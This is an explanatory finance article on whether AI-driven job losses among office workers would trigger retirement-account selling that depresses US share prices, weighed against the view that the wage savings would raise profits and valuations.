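# Would workers displaced by AI sell enough shares to push stock prices down?

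## How job losses could reach share prices

Many Americans in well-paid office jobs buy shares every month because part of each paycheck goes into a retirement account. If AI took over much of their work within a few years, those purchases would stop, and some of those who lost their jobs would have to sell shares to pay their bills. Some investors expect the selling to push the market down, including Carson Block, a short seller (an investor who bets on falling prices). Others expect the wages that companies save to become profits and raise share prices.

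A hypothetical insurance claims manager, aged 48, earns $120,000 a year. Each month she puts $1,000 of her salary into a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, and her employer adds $500, all of which buys shares. When the insurer automates her department, these purchases stop at once. She lives on severance pay and savings for six months, then starts withdrawing $4,000 a month from the account. Because she is under 59½, she owes a 10% penalty ($400 a month) on top of ordinary income tax, but she sells anyway because her mortgage is due. Selling assets to pay living costs or debts, whatever the price, is called forced selling. Her household has gone from buying $1,500 of shares a month to selling $4,000, a swing of $5,500.

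Job losses might affect share prices if they hit several million households, though one household makes no difference. The explanation starts with what a share is worth.

### What a share price is

A share is a claim on the money that a company will pay its owners in future, through dividends or by buying back its own shares. Investors value a dollar due in ten years at less than a dollar today. They divide it by (1 + r) once for each year of waiting, where r, the discount rate, is the yearly return they require. If payouts grow at a steady rate, the discounted amounts add up to a short formula, which finance textbooks call the Gordon growth model:

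P = D / (r − g)

Here P is today's share price, D is the payout per share over the coming year, r is the discount rate and g is the yearly rate at which investors expect payouts to grow. The formula is the sum of D/(1 + r), D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² and so on without end. Each term is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before it, so the total is finite only if r is larger than g.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that a share will pay $2 next year, that investors require a 7% return and that they expect growth of 5%. The price is 2/0.02, or $100. A permanent cut of one tenth in payouts lowers it to $90. A rise in the discount rate from 7% to 7.5% lowers it to $80, and so does a fall in expected growth from 5% to 4.5%. No real company grows at one rate for ever, so the formula is only a rough guide to what a share should cost, but it is more useful for showing how sensitive prices are. Because the gap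 between the discount rate and expected growth is narrow, a change of half a percentage point in either can lower the price more than a lasting drop in payouts.

### Three routes from layoffs to prices

Layoffs can raise or lower profits, and with them D and g. Profits rise when a company replaces employees with software that costs less than their salaries, and fall when its customers lose their salaries and buy less. Both effects can occur at the same company.

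Layoffs can also change the discount rate, r. Frightened investors want a higher return to hold shares, which raises r. If a central bank responds to rising unemployment by cutting interest rates, that pushes r down, because investors compare shares with the return on safe government bonds.

The remaining route is selling pressure, which the claims manager's story illustrates. She sells shares because she needs cash, even though nothing has changed in the companies she owns or in interest rates. Her $4,000 comes from a buyer who now holds the shares, so it is misleading to say, as commentators often do, that money is "leaving the market". Unless companies issue new shares or buy back old ones, investors as a group own as many shares after the trade as before it. The amount that displaced workers sell therefore doesn't determine what happens to prices on its own, because that also depends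 on the price at which others are willing to buy.

If enough investors with spare cash are content with a 7% return, they buy whatever she and others like her sell, and the share price stays at $100. If those investors run out, and the next ones want 7.2% before they will give up their bonds, they will pay only 2/0.022, or about $91. The shares are then 9% cheaper even though the company's prospects haven't changed. In the formula, selling pressure raises r because too few investors are willing to hold the shares at the old return.

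A fall caused only by selling should attract new buyers, because anyone who buys at $91 gets the same payouts for less money, and their buying limits the fall. When prices fall because profits have fallen, there is no such bargain. Prices can also drop with hardly any trading, when bad news leads everyone to lower their estimates of what shares are worth. So if the market fell during a wave of layoffs, that alone would not prove that workers' selling had caused it.

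### How wages reach the market

Employers deduct 401(k) contributions from workers' pay, usually before income tax, and many add a matching amount. Accounts of this type became the main retirement savings of private-sector workers in the three decades to 2022, according to EBRI, a research institute on employee benefits. US retirement assets totaled $49.1 trillion at the end of 2025, by the fund industry's count in PLANSPONSOR's *ICI Fact Book Names 2025 Market Milestones*. That total includes traditional pensions and individual accounts, and a good part of it is in bonds.

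Workers choose from a menu of funds, and many stay in their employer's default. This is often a target-date fund, which holds mostly shares while the worker is young and moves into bonds as retirement approaches. Vanguard's fund for people retiring around 2070 has about 90% of its money in shares, a proportion that will fall to around 30% over 45 years, according to The Economist's *Seniors now own record share of US stocks*.

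Much of this money goes into index funds. An index fund holds the shares in an index in proportion to their weights. If one company makes up 7% of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, a fund that tracks the index puts $70 of each new $1,000 into that company. The manager doesn't judge whether the price is sensible. When investors withdraw money, the fund sells some of every holding in the same proportions.

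A fund nets each day's contributions against that day's withdrawals and buys or sells shares to match the difference. Layoffs could therefore affect the market before any displaced worker sells a share. Workers' contributions cover part of what retirees withdraw, so when contributions fall, the fund has to sell shares to replace that cash.

The tax penalty discourages early withdrawals, but it has exceptions. Workers who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can withdraw from that employer's plan without paying the penalty. Older displaced workers, who tend to have the largest balances, would therefore find it easiest to sell.

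### Who owns the shares

The best evidence on how much such workers could sell comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which publishes quarterly estimates of who owns the country's household wealth. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains the method, which groups households from the richest 0.1% down to the bottom half. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest tenth owned 88% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold outside pensions and retirement accounts, according to Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (2026). The richest 1% own more than half of the total, and International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) puts their holdings at nearly $33 trillion. The other dollar amounts below are calculated from these figures, except the bottom half's $0.37 trillion, which comes from Lichtenberg's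 *The great Boomer hoard* (2026).

| Households by wealth | Share of equities and mutual funds outside pensions | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50.9% | $33 trillion |
| Next 9% | 37% | $24 trillion |
| Next 40% | 11% | $7 trillion |
| Bottom half | 0.6% | $0.4 trillion |

These figures probably overstate how unequally Americans own the stock market. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* combine listed shares with equity in privately held corporations, whose owners are often rich. More importantly, the table leaves out 401(k)s, which are spread far more widely. Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth hold 39.5% of the balances in 401(k)-type plans (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 50th to 90th* percentiles). The richest 0.1% own about a quarter of the shares in the table but only 1.2%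 of those balances (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*). When the outlet that published Liverance's article included retirement accounts, using the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of families, the top tenth's share fell to about 82%.

In the same survey, about 56% of families owned shares in any form in 2025, and 19% owned them directly (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Among the direct owners, the median holding was $30,000 and the average was $524,300, because a few very large portfolios raise the average.

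Age matters as much as wealth, since retired people cannot lose a job to AI. Lichtenberg says baby boomers, who turn 62 to 80 in 2026, own 54% of all US stocks (economists once expected this generation to depress prices by selling stocks in retirement). According to The Economist, Americans aged 70 and over own 39% of stocks and mutual funds, almost twice their usual share between 1989 and 2009. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, puts their holdings at $19.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2025, nearly double those of households under 55. Together, these figures imply that households under 55, which would include most displaced office workers, own roughly a fifth of stocks and mutual funds.

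Ordinary workers therefore could not sell a large part of the market even if they tried. Suppose one in ten households outside the top tenth lost its earnings and sold all its shares within a year, including those in retirement accounts. If those households had average holdings for their group, they would sell a tenth of 18%, or 1.8% of the shares that American households own. That would be an even smaller proportion of the whole market, because foreign investors and institutions own shares too. Few families would sell everything, and the penalty gives them a reason not to.

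Job losses could still push prices down, for two reasons. First, the top tenth is defined by wealth, and some of its members live on salaries. Liverance puts the entry line at a net worth of about $2.54 million, which a pair of senior engineers or lawyers late in their careers can reach with a house and two full retirement accounts. If AI displaced people at that level, the pool of shares at risk would be a good deal larger than 18%. Second, although 1.8% is a small part of all shares, it may be large compared with the amount buyers would absorb in a year without a lower price.

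### Jobs, share prices and bond yields in late 2026

The S&P 500 closed at 7,301.65 on December 4, 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

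Bonds have become a serious alternative to shares. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reported that the 10-year Treasury, a benchmark US government bond, yielded 5.08% on December 2, and that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. High yields already push share prices down because they raise the return investors require from shares. They also give potential buyers of displaced workers' shares the option of earning 5% a year without the risk of owning shares.

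Mass displacement is not visible in the unemployment rate, which fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026. The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million over the same period, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Other parts of the same official release look weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Workers whose pay buys less have less to put into a 401(k), even if they keep their jobs. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics read the release as showing an economy at or near full employment, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described a "low hire, low fire" market.

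The unemployment rate also leaves out people who are not looking for work, and Rainey notes that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. Since the number of unemployed fell by about 0.9 million, the number of people with jobs hardly changed, and the rate fell because people left the workforce. Bill Adams of Fifth Third Commercial Bank, whom Carbonaro quotes, points to an aging population and lower immigration, which may well explain most of the decline. But a 58-year-old claims manager who gave up looking for work after a layoff would also count as having left the labor force, and she would still be living off her retirement account. Employment in insurance, where most jobs are office jobs, has fallen for 13 months in a row, according to Daniel Zhao of the jobs site Glassdoor, who did not attribute the decline to AI.

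Forecasters do not expect unemployment to change sharply in 2027. Carbonaro cites a Philadelphia Federal Reserve survey of professional forecasters, in which the average forecast is 4.3%, and a Congressional Budget Office projection of 4.5%.

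## The case that displaced workers' selling would lower prices

The fullest statement of the selling case is *If you thought the global financial crisis was bad*, which the short seller Carson Block published in The Economist in June 2026. Block expects AI to replace 15% of the jobs in America's knowledge economy within three to four years. People who lose those jobs would stop paying into their retirement accounts and then withdraw money to pay their mortgages. When withdrawals exceeded contributions across the country, index funds would sell shares to raise the cash, and the market would fall. Block expects shares in the largest technology companies to fall furthest, because their prices have depended most on steady buying by these funds. He thinks the crash could cause a financial crisis at least as large as the one in 2007–09.

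Block also expects displaced workers to spend less, but his argument rests mainly on their selling shares. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028, covers the drop in spending in more detail.

He does not say how many people work in the knowledge economy. If the number were 60 million, a round figure used only for illustration, 15% would be 9 million people, more than the total number of unemployed Americans in November 2026. If all 9 million kept looking for work and found none, the unemployment rate would rise from 4% to about 9%, close to its peak after the 2007–09 crisis.

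Block bases the forecast on technology companies, where he says many teams of six or more have shrunk to one person. He considers two objections. The first is the Jevons paradox, the historical pattern in which a technology that makes something cheaper raises demand for it so much that new jobs replace the old ones. Block answers that models double in power about every six months, too fast for displaced workers to learn new skills before the next model overtakes them. The second objection is that companies may adopt AI slowly. He answers that many will have to adopt it quickly to survive, because it will change costs and prices so much.

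### Green's argument about retirement flows

Block credits the financial half of his argument to Michael Green, chief strategist at the fund company Simplify Asset Management. Green made this argument well before Block began to worry about AI. In Narratives Podcast's *Passive Investing, and the China Conflict with Mike Green* (2021), he described index funds as active investors that follow the simplest rule in the world: "did you give me cash? If so, then buy". When investors ask for their cash back, the funds sell.

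Green explained why this rule matters for prices in a 2024 interview, Rational Reminder's *Market Efficiency Is Not The Question*. Investors who judge value are more willing to sell as prices rise, because they expect lower returns from expensive shares, and more willing to buy as prices fall. Their trading reduces price swings. Index funds trade regardless of price, so this effect weakens as savers move money from such investors into index funds. Green concludes that a given amount of buying now raises prices more than it once did, and that the same amount of selling would lower them more.

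Index funds also keep almost no cash. Green's example was Vanguard's total market fund, which then had $1.6 trillion in assets and $80 million in cash, or five cents for every $1,000. The managers must therefore sell shares to meet any sizeable net withdrawal, and they cannot wait for better prices. Green contrasts them with Mark Rubinstein, whose firm developed "portfolio insurance", a strategy of automatically selling stock futures as prices fell. Green says that during the crash of 1987, Rubinstein told a trader not to make the next sale after the trader warned him it would send the market to zero.

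If an index fund sells 1% of its holding in every company, the share prices of large and small companies should fall by about the same percentage, provided that buyers are equally easy to find. Green argues that buyers are harder to find for the largest companies. A professional manager whose clients compare her results with the S&P 500 can leave out Delta Air Lines, but she has to own Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. Many holders of the largest companies therefore own them almost regardless of price, which leaves few investors who would buy more at a small discount.

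Block concludes that shares in the companies building AI would fall the most. These companies are among the largest and have high valuation multiples (share price divided by yearly profit per share). He does not discuss whether they would by then be earning far more from the AI that had replaced the workers, which would support their share prices.

### Why lost contributions matter

Retirement accounts could turn from buying shares to selling them even without layoffs because, as Green points out, contributions depend on wages and withdrawals depend on share prices. If the market doubles, a retiree who withdraws 4% a year takes out twice as many dollars, while workers' salaries and contributions may hardly change. Green says 401(k) withdrawals had already overtaken contributions in late 2018.

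When workers' contributions only slightly exceed retirees' withdrawals, a modest drop in contributions is enough to make the funds sell. Suppose workers pay in $100 for every $90 that retirees withdraw, which leaves the funds $10 to invest. If layoffs cut contributions by 15%, the funds receive $85 and have to sell $5 of assets. People who keep their jobs may save less too. In a May 2026 interview, Buyside Digest's *The Giant Mindless Robot Driving Stocks Is Starting to Falter*, Green said that companies under stress were cutting the matching amounts they add to workers' contributions.

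Displaced workers who sell shares to cover fixed expenses also have to sell more of them when prices fall. The claims manager needs $4,000 a month whatever happens to prices, so she sells 40 shares when they cost $100 each and 50 when they cost $80. By contrast, a retiree who withdraws 4% of an account each year takes out fewer dollars as the account shrinks.

### Why these workers count for more than their number

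The claims manager and her employer put 15% of her $120,000 salary, or $18,000 a year, into her account. A hypothetical warehouse worker who earns $40,000 might save 6% and receive another 3% from his employer, for a total of $3,600 a year. When she loses her job, the market loses as much regular buying as when five workers like him lose theirs. She has probably also built up a much larger balance, so she has more to sell.

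Well-paid workers also tend to have larger mortgages, and a mortgage payment is harder to cut than vacation spending because the household must sell the house or renegotiate the loan. Some also hold shares in their employer, especially in technology, where companies often pay staff partly in stock. Block does not mention employer shares, but they could add to the pressure he describes. If a company lays off several hundred people on the same day, many of them may sell its shares in the same few months. The share price may already have collapsed if the company is cutting jobs because an AI rival has taken its customers.

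But high earners often have more cash, more home equity or a spouse with a salary, any of which would let them put off selling. Block gives no household data on this.

Carson Block's own prediction about who would lose their jobs first also weakens the argument. He expects the disruption to start in law, accounting, tax advice and finance support, particularly among junior and administrative staff, according to ZeroHedge's *Carson Block Turns Bearish, Says AI Threatens 15% Of US Knowledge Jobs* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. A 26-year-old paralegal has been saving for only a few years and has little to sell. If AI mainly displaced workers like that, the market would lose years of future contributions, but there would be few withdrawals.

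Green described a similar pattern in hiring in the May interview. Discussing a paper from Sweden's central bank, he said AI had made people who already know their jobs more valuable and people who need training less valuable. He said hiring had risen 84% for workers aged 55 and over and fallen 25% for those aged 29 and under. For now, employers seem to want older workers, who own the most shares.

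### What Green says about layoffs

Green sees job losses as one of several events that could turn flows negative. Guzman (2026), in *Why The Market Could See A 1929-Style Crash, Warns Mike Green*, lists rising unemployment alongside demographic change and withdrawals by retirees. In March 2026 Market Realist reported Green's view that more layoffs could lead investors to cash out and cause a crash. Two years earlier he had told Rational Reminder that his models showed markets becoming "increasingly reliant on employment".

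But Green has not endorsed Block's forecast. When the interviewer in May asked whether AI and robots might cause worse unemployment than the industrial revolution did, he said he didn't know. He thought it plausible that many service jobs would disappear and leave their workers with no alternative, but called this "a very strong statement" that he was not prepared to make. A month later, in Excess Returns' *Mike Green on Passive Flows and the AI Bubble*, he argued that businesses would gain from automating tasks, which he distinguished from replacing people.

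The flows Green reports do not yet fit the selling case either. In July 2025 he saw money flowing into funds more slowly, and blamed a softening labor market and the withdrawals that older retirees must make by law, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *Passive Mania, Retiring Boomers, and the Quiet Cracks in the Bull Market*. By June 2026, he told Excess Returns, 401(k) flows had weakened somewhat, but flows into exchange-traded funds had just reached a record high. Many investors had bought after prices dipped, and so had computer-driven funds that follow market trends. Green takes this buying as a sign that a bubble is near its end, but it also shows that other investors can more than make up for weaker retirement saving, at least while they expect prices to rise.

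### What has to be true

Displaced workers' selling would cause a large and lasting fall only if four claims hold:

- AI displaces workers quickly, and they do not soon find comparable jobs.
- Their households sell shares rather than cut spending or live on other savings.
- Share prices respond strongly to money moving in and out.
- No large buyer steps in as prices fall.

As evidence of displacement, Block describes the shrinking technology teams, but he names no company and gives no count. He calls the 15% figure "reasonable to believe" but gives no calculation for it. His view was also new in March 2026, when he said he had been "completely sanguine" about the S&P 500 and the economy until a month earlier.

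He has more support for the claim about prices, because he cites research by Green and others. He takes from it a price multiplier (the change in market value for each dollar moved into or out of shares) that may reach 75 to 100 for the largest companies, though he does not explain how the figure was derived.

Both men have a professional interest in this view. Simplify managed a little over $14 billion in May 2026, and Green was developing investment products to take advantage of the effects he describes. He has also written a book on the subject. Block expects disruption from AI to improve conditions for short sellers like himself, according to Hedgeweek's *Carson Block sees renewed tailwinds for short sellers as AI reshapes markets*. By March his firm had placed trades that would pay off if lenders started charging risky borrowers more interest.

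Neither man has simply told people to bet on a crash, though. In February 2026 Block warned that shorting some AI stocks would be "a very, very dangerous game" for now, and his firm had a strategy that bought S&P 500 shares, according to iTiger's *What this famed short seller is waiting for*. Green agreed in 2024 that individual investors should keep buying index funds.

Block simply asserts that households will sell. He mentions mortgages in passing and cites nothing on what unemployed people do with their retirement accounts.

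He also asserts that nobody will buy. "There's nobody there to catch the falling knife," he said in March. Green has tried to explain why buyers might run out. He and two co-authors built a mathematical model in which sharp price swings become almost certain once index funds and similar investors hold more than about 65% of the market, because too little money remains with people free to trade against the swings. In May he put that share at 53% or 54% and said it was rising by about four percentage points a year. By his estimate, the market was still below the threshold in 2026 but could cross it within the period that Block's forecast covers.

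Randolph Cohen of Harvard Business School disputed this view when he debated Green in Rational Reminder's *How Concerned Should We Be About Index Funds?*. Cohen pointed out that target-date funds buy shares after a fall to restore their planned mix of shares and bonds. If a fund has $60 in shares and $40 in bonds, a 20% drop in shares leaves it with $48 in shares out of a total of $88. It then has to buy $4.80 more in shares to get back to 60%. Green accepted that this rebalancing is good for individual savers but argued that it makes the market fragile when nearly everyone does it.

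Layoffs would weaken this source of buying, because displaced workers own target-date funds too. If savers withdrew $8 from the fund after the fall, $80 would remain, and the $48 already in shares would be exactly 60% of it, so the fund would pay the $8 out of its bonds and buy no shares. With larger withdrawals, it would have to sell shares into the falling market.

Block himself expects governments to step in. He writes that the last financial crisis left them with a "well-tested playbook" for restoring liquidity and raising asset prices, and that stabilizing the markets will be the easy part. If he is right, governments would buy on a large scale or at least provide support that brings other buyers back, though this might happen only after prices had crashed.

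## The case that higher profits would raise prices

The claims manager's layoff also raises her former employer's profits. The insurer had been paying $126,000 a year for her, including its retirement contributions. If the software that now does her work costs $30,000 a year, the insurer earns $96,000 more a year before tax, and about $76,000 more after the 21% federal tax on corporate profits. In August 2026, S&P 500 shares traded at 20 times the next year's expected earnings, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). At that multiple, replacing one employee adds about $1.5 million to the insurer's market value.

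Her switch from buying shares to selling them removes $66,000 a year of demand. This would cancel the gain within a year if each of those dollars lowered the market's value by about $23. If she went on selling for five years, less than $5 would be enough. At Block's price multiplier of 75 to 100 for the largest companies, her selling would far outweigh the gain, but at a multiplier of 1 or 2, shareholders would still be well ahead. Prices could also rise before she had sold much, because investors can raise the share price to reflect many years of savings on the day the insurer announces them, while she sells a little each month.

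### Moving five points of output from wages to profits

The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. After-tax corporate profits came to 12.2% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026). Suppose profits start at 12% of output and AI moves another 5% of output from wages to profits. Profits then rise to 17% of output, an increase of about 42%. If companies pay out the same proportion of their profits as before, D in the formula P = D/(r − g) also rises by about 42%. If r − g stays at 4%, the share price rises by the same percentage.

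Displaced workers who own shares would gain too. At $142 a share, the claims manager could get her $4,000 a month by selling 28 shares instead of 40.

A wider gap between r and g can cancel the entire rise in prices. If r − g rises from 4% to about 5.7%, prices end up where they started, because 17 divided by 5.67 is the same as 12 divided by 4. The gap could widen because frightened investors require a higher return, or because they expect falling consumer demand to slow the growth of payouts. If the government also collects 21% of the extra profits, after-tax profits rise by only 33%, and the price gain disappears once r − g reaches 5.3%.

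| r − g after the shift | Change in share prices if the extra profits are untaxed | Change if the government taxes them at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | +42% | +33% |
| 4.5% | +26% | +18% |
| 5% | +13% | +6% |
| 5.5% | +3% | −3% |
| 6% | −6% | −11% |

Five percentage points of output is a very large amount of pay. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports third-quarter profits at an annual rate of $4.42 trillion, which implies output of about $33 trillion. (Its profit share is higher than Baker's because the two use different measures.) Five percent of that output is $1.65 trillion, enough to employ 13 million people at the claims manager's cost. Displacing the 9 million workers in the earlier illustration of Block's forecast would free only 3.4% of output, even if each cost as much as the claims manager and the AI cost nothing.

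The example also depends on the higher profits lasting forever. If investors require a 7% annual return and expect payouts to grow by 3% a year, the first ten years of payouts make up about 32% of a share's price. If profits jumped by 42% and competition brought them back to normal after ten years, the share would be worth only about 13% more today.

### Wages, profits and share values since 1989

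Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson's *How the Wealth Was Won* (2025) provides the best evidence that such a shift raises share prices. In its model of the US stock market, shareholders own all the shares and set their prices, while workers live on their wages and own none. The economists used data on output, profits, interest rates and share values to work out which changes in the economy would have produced the actual rise in the market. The model allows for economic growth, a change in shareholders' part of output, lower interest rates, and a fall in the extra return investors require for taking risk.

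The value of corporate shares per person, after inflation, grew by 7.2% a year from 1989 to 2017. Greenwald and colleagues attribute 40% of the increase, the largest part, to income that moved to shareholders, mostly at the expense of workers' pay. They attribute 25% to economic growth, 21% to a fall in the extra return investors demand for taking risk, and 14% to lower interest rates. An earlier draft by Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald, *How the Wealth Was Won*, put the income shift's contribution at 54%, so the estimate depends a good deal on how the economists set up the model.

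That shift took nearly three decades, during which most people kept their jobs and kept paying into retirement accounts. AI might shift as much income in a few years by eliminating jobs. The workers in the model also own no shares, so they cannot sell any when their income falls. The 40% is therefore an estimate of how higher profits affect prices without forced selling.

Income has continued to move toward shareholders. Baker puts after-tax profits at 5.8% of output in 2000 and 10.7% at the end of 2024, before the rise to 12.2%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports that the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, has fallen to its lowest recorded level. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure and reports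 that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the smallest share in nearly a century.

Share prices can also soar when workers do well. The bond manager PIMCO points out that real wages kept pace with productivity and labor's share of income rose in the late 1990s, as companies adopted personal computers and the internet. The S&P 500 still returned more than 200% between 1995 and its peak in 2000. Profits' share of output was less than half what it is now, but investors paid much more for each dollar of profit. In 2025, by contrast, real wages grew by barely more than 1%, and most of the gains from higher productivity went to owners of capital. PIMCO sees a risk that AI will continue this pattern.

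### AI shares as insurance against displacement

Share prices could rise before anyone loses a job, if people who fear displacement buy AI shares to protect themselves. This idea builds on *Displacement risk and asset returns* by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 2012; titled *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* in 2009). In their model of displacement risk, innovation makes the economy more productive but takes business from established companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Workers would like to insure themselves by owning the companies that will displace them, but they can't, because many of those companies don't exist yet.

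The nearest substitute is a growth stock, a share in an existing company that investors expect to innovate. Growth stocks do relatively well when innovation hurts everyone else, so investors accept a lower average return from them than from value stocks, which are cheap relative to the company's earnings or assets. Gârleanu and colleagues tested this by comparing the consumption of people born in different years. Differences in consumption between generations moved together with the gap in returns between value and growth stocks, as the model predicts.

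Companies that employ many replaceable workers may offer investors some protection too. In *Labor-Technology Substitution*, Zhang (2019) measured how much of each company's labor went into routine tasks that machines could take over. In Zhang's model, a company keeps these workers while business is good, because installing machines would interrupt profitable production. It replaces them when business is bad and the interruption costs less. The chance to cut costs in a slump makes the shares safer. Zhang found that companies with more routine labor were less sensitive to the overall market and had lower expected returns. Other things equal, a lower required return means a higher share price. AI could give companies with many office workers the same option.

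*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies displacement risk to AI. Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper under his direction. The paper describes a household that lives partly on wages and faces a small chance each year of a "singularity", which here means a sudden jump in AI productivity that displaces workers. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less.

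An extra dollar matters more to a household that has just lost a quarter of its consumption. With the degree of risk aversion that the paper assumes, it is worth about 3.2 times as much as before. Dividends on AI shares also more than triple in the singularity. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs the money, and it is willing to pay a high price for them in advance. The paper calculates how many times the yearly dividend an investor would pay for each kind of share:

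| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Other shares also become more expensive. Their dividends rise by 20% in the singularity because the economy grows by half, and the household values that money highly too. In this model, a growing fear of displacement raises share prices across the whole market.

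The figures are illustrative, because Chen chose the size of the displacement and the household's risk aversion rather than estimating them. The table also leaves out the possibility that AI causes human extinction, in which case shares would pay nothing. If one singularity in five ended that way, the 26.5 in the bottom row would fall to 20.5. Government payments to displaced workers would also lower the price of AI shares, because workers would need less insurance. As evidence that demand for this insurance raises AI share prices, Chen cites the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, which has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but concedes that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference.

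A larger problem is that workers who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs would have to sell them after a layoff, unless the dividends were enough to live on. Chen treats all ordinary investors as one household, so nobody in the model loses a job and has to sell to people who kept theirs. In practice, millions of displaced workers might try to sell the same AI shares in the same year and get less than they had counted on. Buying shares as insurance could therefore raise prices before the layoffs and leave more shares to be sold afterwards.

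Robin Hanson, an economist, has proposed assets that pay out only if robots take most jobs. A financial firm would start with a broad fund of shares, bonds and real estate and split each unit into two claims. The first claim turns into a full unit of the fund if mass automation happens by a set date, and becomes worthless if it doesn't. The second claim does the opposite. Workers would buy the first kind, and investors who think mass automation unlikely would buy the second. If a unit of the fund costs $100 and the workers' claim on it costs $2, a worker could spend $2,000 and own $100,000 of the fund, at today's prices, if mass automation happened by the set date. The price of the claim would also give a rough idea of how likely investors think mass automation is.

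Hanson suggests that the claims might pay out if labor force participation fell from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years. Block forecasts nothing close to that, so the claims manager would lose her job and collect nothing. AI shares might pay her something in a milder disruption, but she could lose money on them if the AI boom ended while she kept her job. And if robots took most jobs, workers insured under Hanson's plan would still sell their units of the fund to pay for food and rent. The plan would give them more to sell without adding buyers. Hanson has promoted it for years but has not persuaded people who worry about AI to set it up, and regulations may prevent firms from selling such claims to workers.

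### Who captures AI's profits

The insurer in the example keeps its $96,000 only if its competitors and suppliers let it. Rival insurers can buy the same software. If one of them cuts premiums to win customers, the others have to follow, and they may keep cutting until profits return to about their earlier level. Policyholders then receive most of what the companies used to pay claims managers. The software supplier could also raise its price. If it charged $110,000 a year, the insurer would still save $16,000, but most of the old salary would go to the supplier.

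The owner of an index fund benefits whether the insurer or the supplier profits from AI, as long as both are in the index. She gets nothing from a privately owned supplier, or from suppliers that undercut each other until the software is cheap. The findings of Greenwald and colleagues suggest that from 1989 to 2017 competition was too weak to pass all the gains on to customers. Competition could be stronger with AI, because every insurer can rent much the same model at the same time, so none gets a lasting advantage from it.

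New companies have taken a good part of past growth. In *Drifting apart*, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) compared the total dividends paid by American companies with the dividends on one share of the S&P 500. Dividends per share grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than total dividends. Much of the growth in total dividends came from companies that had newly joined the market. Whenever new companies joined, an investor who wanted to keep owning the whole market had to sell a little of her existing holdings to buy their shares.

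In the five-point example, if AI start-ups took so much business from listed companies that payouts on existing shares grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly, r − g would widen from 4% to 5.7% and prices would not rise at all. Such a slowdown would nearly double the historical drag from new companies. That would be a big change, but a technology able to replace millions of office workers might also let a handful of people build a competitor to an established company.

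Owning shares in the innovating companies does not fully solve the problem. In *Left Behind*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2020) argue that part of the gain always goes to the innovators, who cannot sell claims on ideas they have not had yet. When an engineer leaves a listed company to found a private one, the listed company's shareholders lose future profits. If the new company later lists its shares, public investors may get some of those profits, but they have to pay full price for them.

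Established companies may also lose their business outright. Research by Hobijn and Jovanovic, which Gârleanu and colleagues cite, found that the information technology revolution permanently damaged the companies that were leading when it began. A company that sells tax software could suffer in the same way if its customers switched to a general AI model to prepare their returns. The customers would save money, but the company's staff would lose their jobs and its shareholders would lose money.

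### Profits and share prices in 2026

Recent profits seem to strongly support the optimists. Companies in the S&P 500 kept 15.7 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit in the second quarter of 2026, the highest margin since the data company FactSet began tracking it in 2009 (Butters, 2026, *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years*). FactSet reported that the third-quarter margin was the second highest. By its late-August count, second-quarter earnings were 52% higher than a year earlier, while analysts at the end of June had expected a 23% rise.

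High profits also explain much of the high level of share prices. In August, according to FactSet, investors were paying 20 times the profits that analysts forecast for the coming year. That was almost exactly the average of the previous five years, so prices had risen roughly in line with expected earnings. Baker describes price-earnings ratios as near a record high. FactSet's ratio looks more normal because it uses forecast profits, and those forecasts are based on the boom continuing.

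There is much less evidence that the profits come from replacing workers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed the most to the record second-quarter margin because its earnings were unusually far above forecasts. Three of the "Magnificent 7", a group of very large technology companies, drove the growth in first-quarter earnings, according to FactSet. When Butters looked at early first-quarter results in April, margins had risen over the year in only five of the index's eleven sectors. Information technology had the largest increase, from 25.4% to 29.1%. If companies throughout the economy were increasing profits by replacing office workers, margins should be rising in most sectors.

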